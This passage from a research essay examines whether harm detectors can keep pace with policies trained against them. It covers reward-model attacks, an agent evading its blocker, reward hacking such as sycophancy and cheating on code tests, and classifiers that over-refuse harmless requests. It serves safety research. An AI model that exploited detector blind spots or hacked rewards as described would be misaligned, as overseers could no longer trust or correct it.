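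When classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The attacker often wrote harmless text that one classifier mistakenly flagged, whereas the researchers wanted descriptions of injuries that one classifier missed. Its outputs also became repetitive. The researchers dropped the idea without collecting rigorous data. Redwood's researchers had said in May 2022 that, because of the equal-knowledge argument, they hadn't bothered to train such a policy, so the appendix may describe a later attempt.

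*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports a related failure. Its attacker was trained to write prompts that would get harmful answers from another model, and earned reward whenever a safety evaluator judged the attack successful. The reward kept rising, but the prompts gradually stopped asking for anything harmful. The evaluator still gave a high score to one prompt that was meant to obtain a social security number but ended up containing only rules for formatting the response.

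The errors that training exploits depend on the reward. This attacker earned reward when the evaluator reported harm, so it learned to cause false alarms, whereas a policy penalized for reported harm would learn to cause misses. In both cases, the frozen judge's score improves but the behavior it is supposed to measure does not.

Bukharin and colleagues avoided the problem of undirected disagreement by treating their two reward models differently. Their method, Adv-RM, searches for bad answers that a target reward model scores too highly. The attacker's reward is

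R₁ − λ · R₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise,

where R₁ is the target model's score, R₂ is a second reward model's score, and T is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's answers to the same prompt. C is a constant chosen so that an answer below T always earns less than one above it. The attacker therefore has to satisfy the target first, and then earns more for answers that the second model dislikes.

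The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12, with scores rescaled so that one unit is a standard deviation. Suppose λ is 10 and both models give an answer a score of +1. The attacker's reward is 1 − 10 = −9. If the second model gives the answer −2, the reward is 1 + 20 = 21. An answer that the second model scores high and the target scores low falls below T and gets a reward even lower than −9, so the attacker has no reason to search for errors of this kind. In one controlled test, giving the two models equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

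Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large reward models and checked whether judges preferred the starting model's answer to the attacker's:

| Target reward model | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | What the target rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | Answers that repeated the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of long answers |
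| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | Answers without punctuation |

The paper says the attack succeeds more than 80% of the time, which slightly overstates the rate for the largest model. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary policy against each reward model for three times as long as was needed for the best performance. Human judges found that its answers fooled the reward model only 18–24% of the time. An attacker rewarded for finding errors can thus expose weaknesses that a normal policy rarely reaches, giving the developer examples to train on before the policy finds them.

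The judges also disagreed widely about the Llama-Nemotron attacks. Human judges counted 83% as successful, but Llama 405B counted only 24%. Part of the gap may exist because the language-model judges had to prefer the same answer in both orders, and people judged only 50 examples per method. But the researchers also warn that these attacks can fool the judges. If Llama 405B had been the oracle, it would have missed many of the errors the attacker found.

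The three reward models had different weaknesses, and attacks on one transferred weakly or not at all to the others. This supports using a second detector, since it may catch much of what the first misses.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs of answers to its training data in each round and trained a new reward model from scratch. Each pair ranked the attacker's answer below a good answer from the starting model. The researchers relied on the attack's high success rate instead of human labels, so any answer that the second model wrongly disliked would have entered the data with the wrong label.

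After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. The process used 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the attacker's answers were so similar that the reward model overfitted to them.

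### What a failed attack shows

An attack may stop working because the detector has become robust, but also because the attacker is failing to find new attacks or no longer gets a useful reward signal. Adv-RM's attacker relies on the second reward model to identify bad answers, so it earns little reward for a bad answer that both models score highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such cases.

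Suppose the target has 100 blind spots and the second model shares 30 of them. The attacker can find only the other 70. Once retraining closes those 70, the attack fails, although the other 30 remain. A policy trained against the target could still find them, because its reward doesn't depend on the second model.

On real preference data, the repaired reward models delayed the point at which further policy training stopped helping, but did not remove it. Ordinary policy training seems to have eventually exposed weaknesses that the attacker could no longer find. A developer therefore shouldn't treat an attacker's failure to find weaknesses as proof that policy training won't expose any.

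Less varied attacks can also make a detector look stronger than it is. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studies this problem in an attacker and a defending language model that train against each other. For each update, the attacker writes 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful behaviors. The defender trains only after two attacker updates, and only if at least four successful examples are available. An attacker that kept repeating one blocked trick could produce fewer than four, and the defender would stop learning while many other attacks might still work.

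But attackers don't always become repetitive. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) trained attackers and defenders together in groups of language-model agents. The attacks became less varied at times but more varied overall. In one set of tests, attacks were 12% less successful against these defenders than against defenders trained with a fixed attacker. The study measures how well the defending models behave, so it supports the general idea of adaptive attacks but doesn't show that a harm detector would keep pace.

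A developer could check a failed attack by training a new attacker from scratch, changing its reward, or giving people time to look for errors. If none of these finds much, the evidence that the detector is robust becomes much stronger. Bukharin and colleagues did run the most relevant check. They trained a policy against the repaired model to see when it started to go wrong.

### A policy that got past its blocker

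In an early case, an agent playing a video game found a blind spot in its harm detector. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch the agent for about four and a half hours and block any catastrophic move. They then trained a classifier, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker replaced moves it judged catastrophic with safe ones and penalized the agent for attempting them.

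In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the researchers defined moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. The blocker prevented every catastrophe. It also worked on agents it hadn't trained with, including one that had previously earned reward for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker for Space Invaders, where the agent wasn't allowed to shoot its own defenses, also succeeded completely. If a harm is so simple that the detector has no blind spots to exploit, the detector doesn't have to keep pace with the policy.

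Road Runner was harder. The agent controls a bird fleeing a coyote, and the researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. But if the agent dies at the right moment, it repeats part of that level, where it can earn more points than on the second level. As in the example with 100 kinds of harm, a harmful action that got past the detector would earn more than safe play.

The blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another form, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers think the blocker failed because this position was unusual. In preliminary experiments, an agent had found different tricks that got past an earlier blocker.

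The repair was quick. Saunders and colleagues looked through the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained it:

| Road Runner agent | Deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 |
| First blocker, average over training | 0.002 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 |

Twenty minutes of work reduced deaths by a factor of 20. This supports the view that a detector can recover after a policy gets past it. But the researchers corrected old labels and don't describe adding examples of the new trick, so the experiment tests the value of accurate labels more directly than it tests co-training. They also report only one repair of this blocker. Deaths did not fall to zero, and we don't know whether the agent would have found another trick with more training.

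The paper also gives a formula for the human time needed to train a blocker:

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to label one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about four hours. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days.

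We can apply the same t and N to the Road Runner death rates. While the first blocker was failing, the agent died once per 500 frames on average, so collecting 120 examples would take about 13 hours of labeling. After the repair, it died once per 10,000 frames, and collecting them would take about 11 days. The next repair therefore takes 20 times as much labeling if the developer labels frames at random. The extra time may be acceptable if harm is also 20 times rarer, but a developer who can tolerate almost no catastrophes will run out of labeling time before reaching that level.

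Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the human time that oversight requires. An agent could seek out catastrophes early in training, while people are still watching it, or the system could call on a person only when the agent approaches danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. For text models, a trained attacker similarly seeks out failures.

### Reward models that learn from later policies

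Wolf and colleagues come closer to a controlled test of repeated retraining. Their most reliable method restarted the policy each round and trained it for the same 6,000 steps, so the main difference between rounds was the reward model. The first reward model learned from the original policy's answers, and later ones also learned from answers by policies trained against an earlier reward model.

This makes the first round a useful stand-in for a frozen detector. Under strong optimization, the true score collapsed for the first-round policy but not for the fourth-round policy. With pooled data, the later reward models also had more examples, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference. But reward models trained only on the latest round's answers also prevented the collapse, even though they had no more data than the first one. Their advantage must have come largely from training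 on the kinds of answers that optimization produces, which is what co-training is supposed to provide. This is the best evidence here that labels on the policy's own outputs are more useful than the same number of labels on the original policy's outputs. However, Wolf and colleagues repeated this version only four times, compared with eight for the others.

A weakness remains that the average scores don't show. The researchers also compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with the distribution of true scores, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is zero if two distributions are identical. In every round, the difference eventually grew as training moved the policy far from its starting point, and it grew fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore let the policy move further before the reward model became unreliable, but the reward model still became unreliable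 eventually.

For a harm detector, this remaining disagreement could matter more than the average, because further training can make rare but highly rewarded errors common.

Larger reward models did better in these experiments, which fits the argument that a detector falls behind partly because it is too small. But the comparison covers only models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. The simulated labeler also had about 17 times as many parameters as the policy it judged. A developer training a frontier policy won't have a labeler with such a large advantage.

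### Detectors trained against an attacker and then frozen

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested a compromise between co-training and a frozen detector. They kept a reward model fixed and trained two other models around it. The "Hacker" learned to get high rewards without being caught, and the "Auditor", a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal features, learned to recognize the Hacker's answers. Once this contest was over, the researchers froze the Auditor and trained a new policy, whose reward was

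R × A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate that an answer is genuine, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly suspicion reduces the reward. If A is close to zero, an answer earns almost nothing however high its original score.

The experiments covered answers that abandon the truth to agree with the user (sycophancy), unnecessarily long answers, and code that cheats on its tests. These are the results for two of the behaviors with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters:

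| Training method | Sycophancy | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Frozen Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Ordinary training raised sycophancy by 33.5 percentage points. The Auditor prevented about 93% of this increase and about 73% of the increase in cheating, and the policy stayed almost as helpful as one trained without the Auditor. A detector trained beforehand against an attacker can therefore keep much of its value against a policy after the developer stops updating it.

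Even so, the policy cheated on code tests nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the Auditor is safe because an ordinary policy puts less pressure on it than a Hacker trained to evade it, and because a fixed detector gives a steadier reward. The code results make the first reason less certain, since the policy might have found cheats that the Auditor missed. Alternatively, the Auditor might have recognized the cheats without reducing the reward enough. A version that kept updating the Auditor would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

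The Auditor also learned from bad examples selected by a formula, without an oracle to check each of the Hacker's answers. The formula selected answers that scored above the human-preferred answer and whose internal features differed from the rejected answer's in a direction that was unusual compared with how preferred answers differed from rejected ones. An exploit whose features inside the reward model resembled those of a genuine improvement would not have become a training example.

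Retraining the reward model on the same Hacker's answers worked less well than the Auditor, so how the developer uses adversarial examples can matter as much as finding them. A separate detector that reads internal features may learn something from those examples that a reward model does not learn through ordinary retraining. But the measured behaviors are bad habits rather than catastrophes, and the remaining rate of 18.4% is weak evidence about the rare failures that a harm detector is meant to stop.

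*FORK* (2026) updates a guardrail, which decides what an AI agent may do, by adding written lessons to a library. The lessons come from successful attacks, near misses, and harmless requests that the guardrail refused. The system counts only harm it can verify and ignores an attacker's claim of success, which protects the guardrail from learning from fake attacks like the formatting prompt above. But the attacks come from an outside attacker, and FORK does not train the agent to get past the guardrail.

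Tan and colleagues updated their evaluator during policy training but didn't test it on the trained policy's answers. None of these 2026 experiments measures whether a harm detector that keeps learning from the policy misses less of that policy's harm over time than a frozen detector.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test needs a task where harm is easy to verify and sometimes improves the policy's performance. For example, a policy could write programs that complete a job inside a sealed test computer, where deleting a protected file counts as a catastrophe. Deleting the file would make some jobs faster. The oracle would run each program and check whether the file was deleted, while the detector would have to judge from the code alone.

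The developer would train the same starting policy under four conditions:

| Condition | What the detector learns from in each round |
|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing new |
| More ordinary labels | New outputs from the starting policy |
| Co-training | New outputs from the current policy |
| Separate attacker | Outputs from a model trained to fool the detector |

Every condition except the frozen one would use the same number of new labels. All four conditions would use the same reward, penalty weight, number of policy updates and limit on how far the policy can move. After each retraining, the developer would reset the threshold so that the detector flagged the same share of a fixed set of harmless programs, because otherwise a detector could appear to keep pace by flagging more programs of every kind, harmful or harmless.

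The developer would measure the share of all programs that delete the file and pass the detector. It would do this just before each detector update, when the policy has had the most time to exploit the detector's blind spots. Reliably detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% (80% of the time, at the 5% significance level) would take about 4,700 labeled programs per measurement, which an automatic oracle could easily provide. Redwood had to pay people to label 100,033 excerpts and still couldn't measure a difference between its detectors.

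The experiment should run for at least a dozen rounds. Wolf and colleagues stopped after four, but the toy race can look promising for longer than that before it levels off. The developer should also repeat each condition several times with different random starting points, because a single policy might by chance never find the detector's worst blind spot.

If the peak in missed harm falls each round with co-training but not with more ordinary labels, the detector is keeping pace because it learns from the policy's own outputs. If the peak falls equally in both conditions, the original detector only needed more data. If the peak stays level or rises with co-training, the detector is falling behind even with perfect labels, and an imperfect oracle would probably make this worse.

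Low peaks could also mean that the policy has stopped exploring. To check this, the developer should freeze each final detector, train a fresh policy from the original model against it, and count how many updates the policy needs to find a harmful program that the detector misses. Repeating the experiment with larger policies and a detector of the same size would show whether the result holds as the gap in ability grows.

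## What repeated retraining does to false alarms

A detector can always miss less harm by flagging more of everything, so a fall in misses means little if false alarms have risen. Ziegler and colleagues measured false alarms for all four versions of their injury detector, on the same 100,033 ordinary story excerpts:

| Detector | Threshold | False positive rate | Filtered text preferred to unfiltered |
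|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.174% | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| After manual attacks | 0.208% | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| After paraphrases | 0.174% | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| After tool-assisted attacks | 0.18% | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The false positive rate rose for two rounds and then fell below its starting point. Each rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 percentage points either way, but that reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test excerpts. The researchers trained 25 models for each version and kept one, so some of the change may come from which model they kept.

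The result also depends partly on how Ziegler and colleagues set the thresholds. They set each one as low as they could without noticeably hurting the quality of the filtered text, which tends to hold the false positive rate steady. Their comparison across a range of thresholds is better evidence. In that comparison, the retrained detectors' tradeoff between misses and false alarms on ordinary excerpts was not noticeably worse than the original detector's.

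### Why a 25% false alarm rate did little damage

The test set contained 97,586 harmless excerpts and 2,447 injurious ones. The final detector flagged 24.5% of the harmless excerpts, or about 23,900, and all but two of the injurious ones, so about 9% of its flags were correct. If injuries were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, about 1% would be correct. The share of correct flags therefore falls as a policy becomes safer, even if the detector doesn't change.

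Even so, text quality stayed about the same. When contractors compared filtered with unfiltered sentences, the filtered ones won 49.4% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, so 50% would mean no loss. A story can continue in many harmless ways, and the system could try up to 100 sentences before giving up.

The false alarms were unevenly spread, however. The detectors rejected about 25% of random excerpts but 50–60% of the sentences the filtered system proposed. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the detector rejects 20% of sentences for 90 prompts and 90% for another 10. A random sentence then has a 27% chance of rejection. But each of the 10 difficult prompts needs ten attempts on average to produce an accepted sentence, so they account for nearly half of all attempts, and the detector rejects 53% of what the system proposes.

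For a few prompts, the detector rejected all 100 attempts. The paper's appendix lists about four such prompts for the original detector and 13 for the final one, out of 5,000 each. Some of these prompts were violent scenes in which an injury was likely, but the version trained on paraphrases also blocked every continuation of a potion recipe, a fishing scene and an encyclopedia passage about eye color. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they show that an average quality score can hide complete failure on a few inputs.

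False alarms would do much more harm on a task with few acceptable answers. Suppose a detector wrongly flags each acceptable answer with a probability of 24.5%, and always gives the same answer the same verdict. If a task has only one acceptable answer, there is a 24.5% chance that the policy has no acceptable answer it can give without being flagged. If errors are independent, that chance falls to 6% with two acceptable answers and below 0.1% with five. But the errors may not be independent. If every sound plan for demolishing a building mentions explosives, a detector that reacts to explosives will flag them all. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their reliability to the strict thresholds that story writing allowed, and say that future work needs to test whether other open-ended tasks allow them too.

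### How retraining can add false alarms

Training data for detectors usually contains too few harmful examples, so developers repeat them. Ziegler and colleagues repeated injurious excerpts up to five times. If 10% of the data is harmful, including each harmful example five times raises the harmful share to 36%. The detector then learns to predict harm more often than it occurs.

Redwood's rule of counting unsure cases as injurious also tends to increase false alarms. Because of a miscommunication with the labeling company, the test set had no "Unsure" option, so labelers had to choose yes or no. Some of the measured false alarms may therefore be borderline cases that the training rules would have counted as injurious.

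The problem is larger if the developer labels the policy's outputs as harmful without checking them. If Redwood's researchers had assumed that all their paraphrases described injuries, they would have added about 9,900 harmless excerpts to the training data with the wrong label. Lipton and colleagues make a milder form of this assumption in their intrinsic fear method, where they label every state within the fear radius as dangerous. If the radius is 20 moves and the fatal mistake came five moves before the end, up to 15 of those labels could be wrong.

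Co-training can repeat these errors every round. If the set of harmful examples grows and the set of harmless ones does not, the detector will be trained on a higher share of harmful examples each round, even as the policy becomes safer.

### Correcting the score

Repeating harmful examples changes what a score means, but a developer can undo this with a short calculation. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Write π for the share of harm among the policy's real outputs and q for its share in the training batches. If the detector has fitted its training data well, then

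true odds = score odds × π/(1 − π) × (1 − q)/q.

Suppose that 1% of real outputs are harmful and that the developer trains the detector on half harmful and half harmless examples, as intrinsic fear does. The last factor is 1 and the middle one is 1/99, which gives these corrections:

| Detector's score | Corrected chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

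A developer who only compares scores with a threshold can move the threshold instead of applying the correction, because the correction never changes which of two outputs scores higher. But a 50% threshold that made sense for one training mix could flag many more harmless outputs after the mix changes.

Leaving the score uncorrected does more damage when it is used as a penalty, because the penalty depends on the score's size. With λ = 10, an output with a 1% chance of harm should lose 0.1 and one with a 0.1% chance should lose 0.01. With uncorrected scores, they lose 5.0 and 0.9. The policy would then give up about 4 points of usefulness to switch from the first output to the second, although the reduction in risk justifies giving up only 0.09.

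The correction needs a current estimate of π. If training lowers the real rate of harm from 1% to 0.01%, a score of 50% now corresponds to a 0.01% chance of harm. The developer can estimate π by labeling a random sample of the policy's outputs, although the sample has to grow as harm becomes rarer. The formula also assumes that the training examples of harm resemble the harm the policy produces. Examples an attacker wrote to fool the detector don't meet this condition, so a developer who uses them should check the corrected scores against fresh labels.

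### False alarms that hide themselves

A false alarm has a different effect in a filter than in a penalty. A filter discards the output but doesn't change the policy, so the policy keeps producing similar outputs. The developer can label some of the discarded outputs, find the mistake and correct the detector.

A penalized policy learns to stop producing them. Suppose that 5% of an engineering assistant's plans use a safe welding method that the detector wrongly flags. These plans are as useful as any others, each flag subtracts 10, and the developer limits optimization with β = 1. The formula for limited optimization then gives:

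| Method | Welding plans per 10,000 outputs | False positive rate on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 5% |
| Filter | 500 | 5% |
| Penalty | 0.02 | 0.0002% |

After training with the penalty, labeling 10,000 random outputs would almost certainly reveal no false alarms, so the measured false positive rate would look excellent even though the detector is as wrong about welding as it was before.

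Training teaches the policy to avoid harmless methods that the detector wrongly flags, but it makes harmful methods more common when the detector misses them and they raise reward. Co-training therefore tends to expose the detector's misses and conceal its false alarms. Each round may add a few more harmless methods that the policy avoids, with no examples of them in its outputs to correct the detector.

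A replay buffer helps if it contains harmless welding plans from before the penalty took effect. The developer can also keep sampling from the starting policy, but it may be too weak to produce the useful plans a better one would find. A stronger remedy is to train a second policy for usefulness alone, keep it in a sealed environment, and label the outputs that the detector flags. Some will be harmful, because nothing in that policy's training discourages harm, but the harmless ones would show what the penalized policy has learned to avoid.

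### How much reward false alarms can cost

The assistant loses no reward by avoiding the welding plans if other methods work equally well. Lipton and colleagues prove a general limit on the lost reward. They assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and that the best policy enters the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time. Training with a perfect fear model and a penalty weight λ then finds a policy whose average true reward is at most λε below the best possible.

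The proof is short. Write R(M) for the average true reward of a policy M and F(M) for its average fear score. Let M* be the best policy by true reward, and M′ the best by penalized reward. Because M′ is the best under the penalty, it does at least as well there as M* does:

R(M′) − λ · F(M′) ≥ R(M*) − λ · F(M*).

Rearranging gives

R(M*) − R(M′) ≤ λ · [F(M*) − F(M′)] ≤ λ · F(M*).

If the fear model scores only the danger zone above zero, F(M*) is at most ε, which gives the theorem. But the same steps hold for any scores between 0 and 1, even wrong ones, so for a detector with false alarms we can replace ε with the rate at which the best policy enters flagged states. If that policy is harmless, this rate is the detector's false positive rate f on the policy's own states, and the loss is at most λf.

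Because the average reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1. The bound becomes useless once λf reaches 1:

| Penalty weight λ | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 24.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Useless |
| 40 | 0.4 | Useless | Useless |

A false positive rate like Redwood's would still give a meaningful guarantee at the Atari games' weight of 0.5, but at Adventure Seeker's weight of 40, the rate would have to stay below 2.5%.

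The actual loss is often smaller than the bound. The middle expression in the proof depends on the difference between two average scores, so false alarms that affect every policy equally don't change which policy is best. They do harm when a less useful policy avoids them. Suppose a useful plan earns 1.0, while a refusal earns 0.1 and never triggers the detector. With λ = 10 and a false positive rate of 8%, useful plans still earn 0.2 on average after the penalty, more than a refusal. At 10% they earn zero, so the best policy refuses every request. Before the penalty, that policy earns 0.9 less than the useful one, which is close to the bound of 1.0.

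Lipton and colleagues also bound the performance lost to errors in a fear model that learns from N examples. The bound is proportional to λ/N, so it shrinks as N grows, but it also includes a constant of 3,200 multiplied by the fear model's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a model can fit. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and λ = 10, it would take about 32 million examples to bring the bound below 1. The bound also counts errors against true labels from the states that matter, and a policy that avoids falsely flagged states won't supply those labels.

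### False refusals in deployed classifiers

Deployed safety classifiers show how far a developer can reduce false alarms when the detector is separate from policy training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They generated synthetic training examples from a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden topics, and added attacks written by another language model.

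Their first version withstood thousands of hours of human attacks, but it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. The improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the earlier attacks succeeded against it. A version limited to chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. These results suggest that a detector can become more resistant to attacks without raising more false alarms. Part of the improvement seems to have come from teaching the classifiers what is harmless, which co-training does not do by itself.

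Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later systems:

| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

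Every later system refused less traffic than the first and had fewer serious vulnerabilities. The final step cut vulnerabilities further, based on a single one found in about 198,000 attempts, but raised refusals slightly. In that system, a lightweight probe sent 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which approved more than 99% of what it received. A false alarm at the first stage therefore used some computation but did not cause a refusal. In co-training, a developer could likewise apply the penalty only after a second check.

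False-alarm rates can be low overall but much higher in particular fields. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with strong biology skills, is a clearer example. Anthropic set the model's classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. Tech Jack Solutions cites an Anthropic figure that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger a switch to another model. But in an informal outside test in June 2026, seconds0 found that the safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%.

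*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. According to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*, the company rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and updated the training data, but kept the restrictions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. When the classifier fires, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which has weaker biology skills, so a false alarm harms users less than an outright refusal would.

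Open guard models, which sort requests into harmful and harmless, vary even more. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, tested several on 5,711 harmless and 3,063 harmful inputs:

| Guard model | Harmless inputs judged correctly | Harmful inputs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 57% | 96% |
| Llama-Guard-4 | 64% | 94% |
| WildGuard | 92% | 89% |
| GuardAdvisor | 95% | 86% |

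Llama-Guard-3 caught the most harm but wrongly flagged 43% of harmless inputs. GuardAdvisor, the researchers' own model, also became overcautious after heavy training on labeled examples, so they added a stage of reinforcement learning to recalibrate it. When the harmless examples in that stage resembled the earlier ones, the model's training reward was nearly perfect, but it did worse on new harmless inputs. The researchers fixed this by adding harmless datasets the model hadn't seen. This suggests that replaying the same harmless examples in every round of co-training may not be enough to limit false alarms.

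Models can refuse too much even without a separate detector. *BioFirewall* (2026) used Claude models to screen biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of toxins and 38% of harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins (76%) and far fewer harmless sequences (7%).

None of the studies above trained its classifier jointly with a policy that the classifier penalized. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as checks on requests, not as part of the model's reward, and Cunningham and colleagues leave closer integration with the model to future work. The low refusal rates show that accurate detectors are possible, but users kept sending these systems all kinds of harmless requests. A penalized policy would gradually stop producing a similar range of harmless examples.

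### What to measure at each round

A developer who co-trains a detector should record at least the following after each update:

1. The false positive rate on a fixed set of harmless outputs, collected before the penalty took effect and broken down by subject.
2. The false positive rate on new harmless outputs from a policy trained for usefulness alone.
3. The miss rate at a threshold that gives the same false positive rate as in earlier rounds.
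4. The share of tasks for which the detector rejects every acceptable answer.
5. The policy's usefulness, compared with that of the policy trained without a penalty.

The first measurement can use a large set because the developer can run every new detector on the same outputs without new labels. Reliably detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1% takes about 47,000 harmless outputs if each detector gets a separate sample, and usually fewer if both run on the same ones. The second measurement requires more labeling, since the oracle has to check the flagged outputs, but it can reveal false alarms on methods that nobody had discovered when the fixed set was collected. If the false positive rate falls on the penalized policy's outputs but not on either of these sets, the policy has learned to avoid the false alarms and the detector has not improved.

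## Whether joint training stays stable

A detector can look accurate after every update while the policy keeps returning to harm that an earlier version of the detector caught. Researchers have studied this cycling most closely in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Amodei and colleagues compared to their reward agent.

### How a generative adversarial network trains

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs. The generator G turns random numbers z into a sample, and the discriminator D returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that a sample x came from real data. Both networks train on the same quantity:

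V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average is over real samples and the second over generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V, which means scoring real samples high and generated ones low. It adjusts the generator to lower V, which means producing samples that the discriminator scores high. This is called a minimax objective, because one network minimizes what the other maximizes.

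For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the probabilities of x among real and generated samples. If one kind of image makes up 3% of the real samples and 1% of the generated ones, its best score is 75%. Once the generator matches the real data exactly, the best score is 50% for everything, so the discriminator can only guess. At this equilibrium, neither network can improve by changing alone.

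Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches the equilibrium if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum after every generator update, and each update adjusts the generator's distribution directly, in small steps. The proof doesn't cover real training, which adjusts network weights instead and trains the discriminator for only a few steps between generator updates.

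*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains why GAN training is a game rather than an ordinary optimization problem. Each network's loss depends on both networks' parameters, but each network controls only its own. So after one network takes a step that lowers its loss, the other network's next step can raise it again.

### A game that goes in circles

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the simplest game with this problem. One player changes x to lower the product xy, and the other changes y to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0.

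We can read x as the policy's use of some tactic, compared with a normal level, and y as the weight that the detector puts on that tactic as a sign of harm. A negative x means that the policy uses the tactic less than normal, and a negative y means that the detector treats it as a sign of safety. If both players take a gradient step at the same time, with step size η (eta), then

new x = x − ηy, and new y = y + ηx.

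Squaring and adding these gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01, and the distance itself by about 1.005. After 100 steps the distance has grown about 1.64-fold. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the game runs like this:

| Step | x (use of the tactic) | y (detector's weight) | State of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
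| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | The policy uses the tactic and the detector ignores it |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | The detector penalizes it and its use is back to normal |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | The policy avoids it and the detector's weight is gone |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | The detector favors it and the policy is returning to it |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | The policy uses it more than at the start |

A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With η = 0.01, a full circle takes about 628 steps and adds 3% to the distance, compared with 37% per circle at η = 0.1.

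Co-training usually updates the two models in turn. Gidel and colleagues show that if y responds to the new x instead of the old one, the distance from equilibrium stays bounded, but x and y still cycle without converging. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) describes cycles as perhaps the most prominent failure of GAN training and notes that they could turn into chaotic movement that never repeats.

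### Why a harm detector has a steadier target

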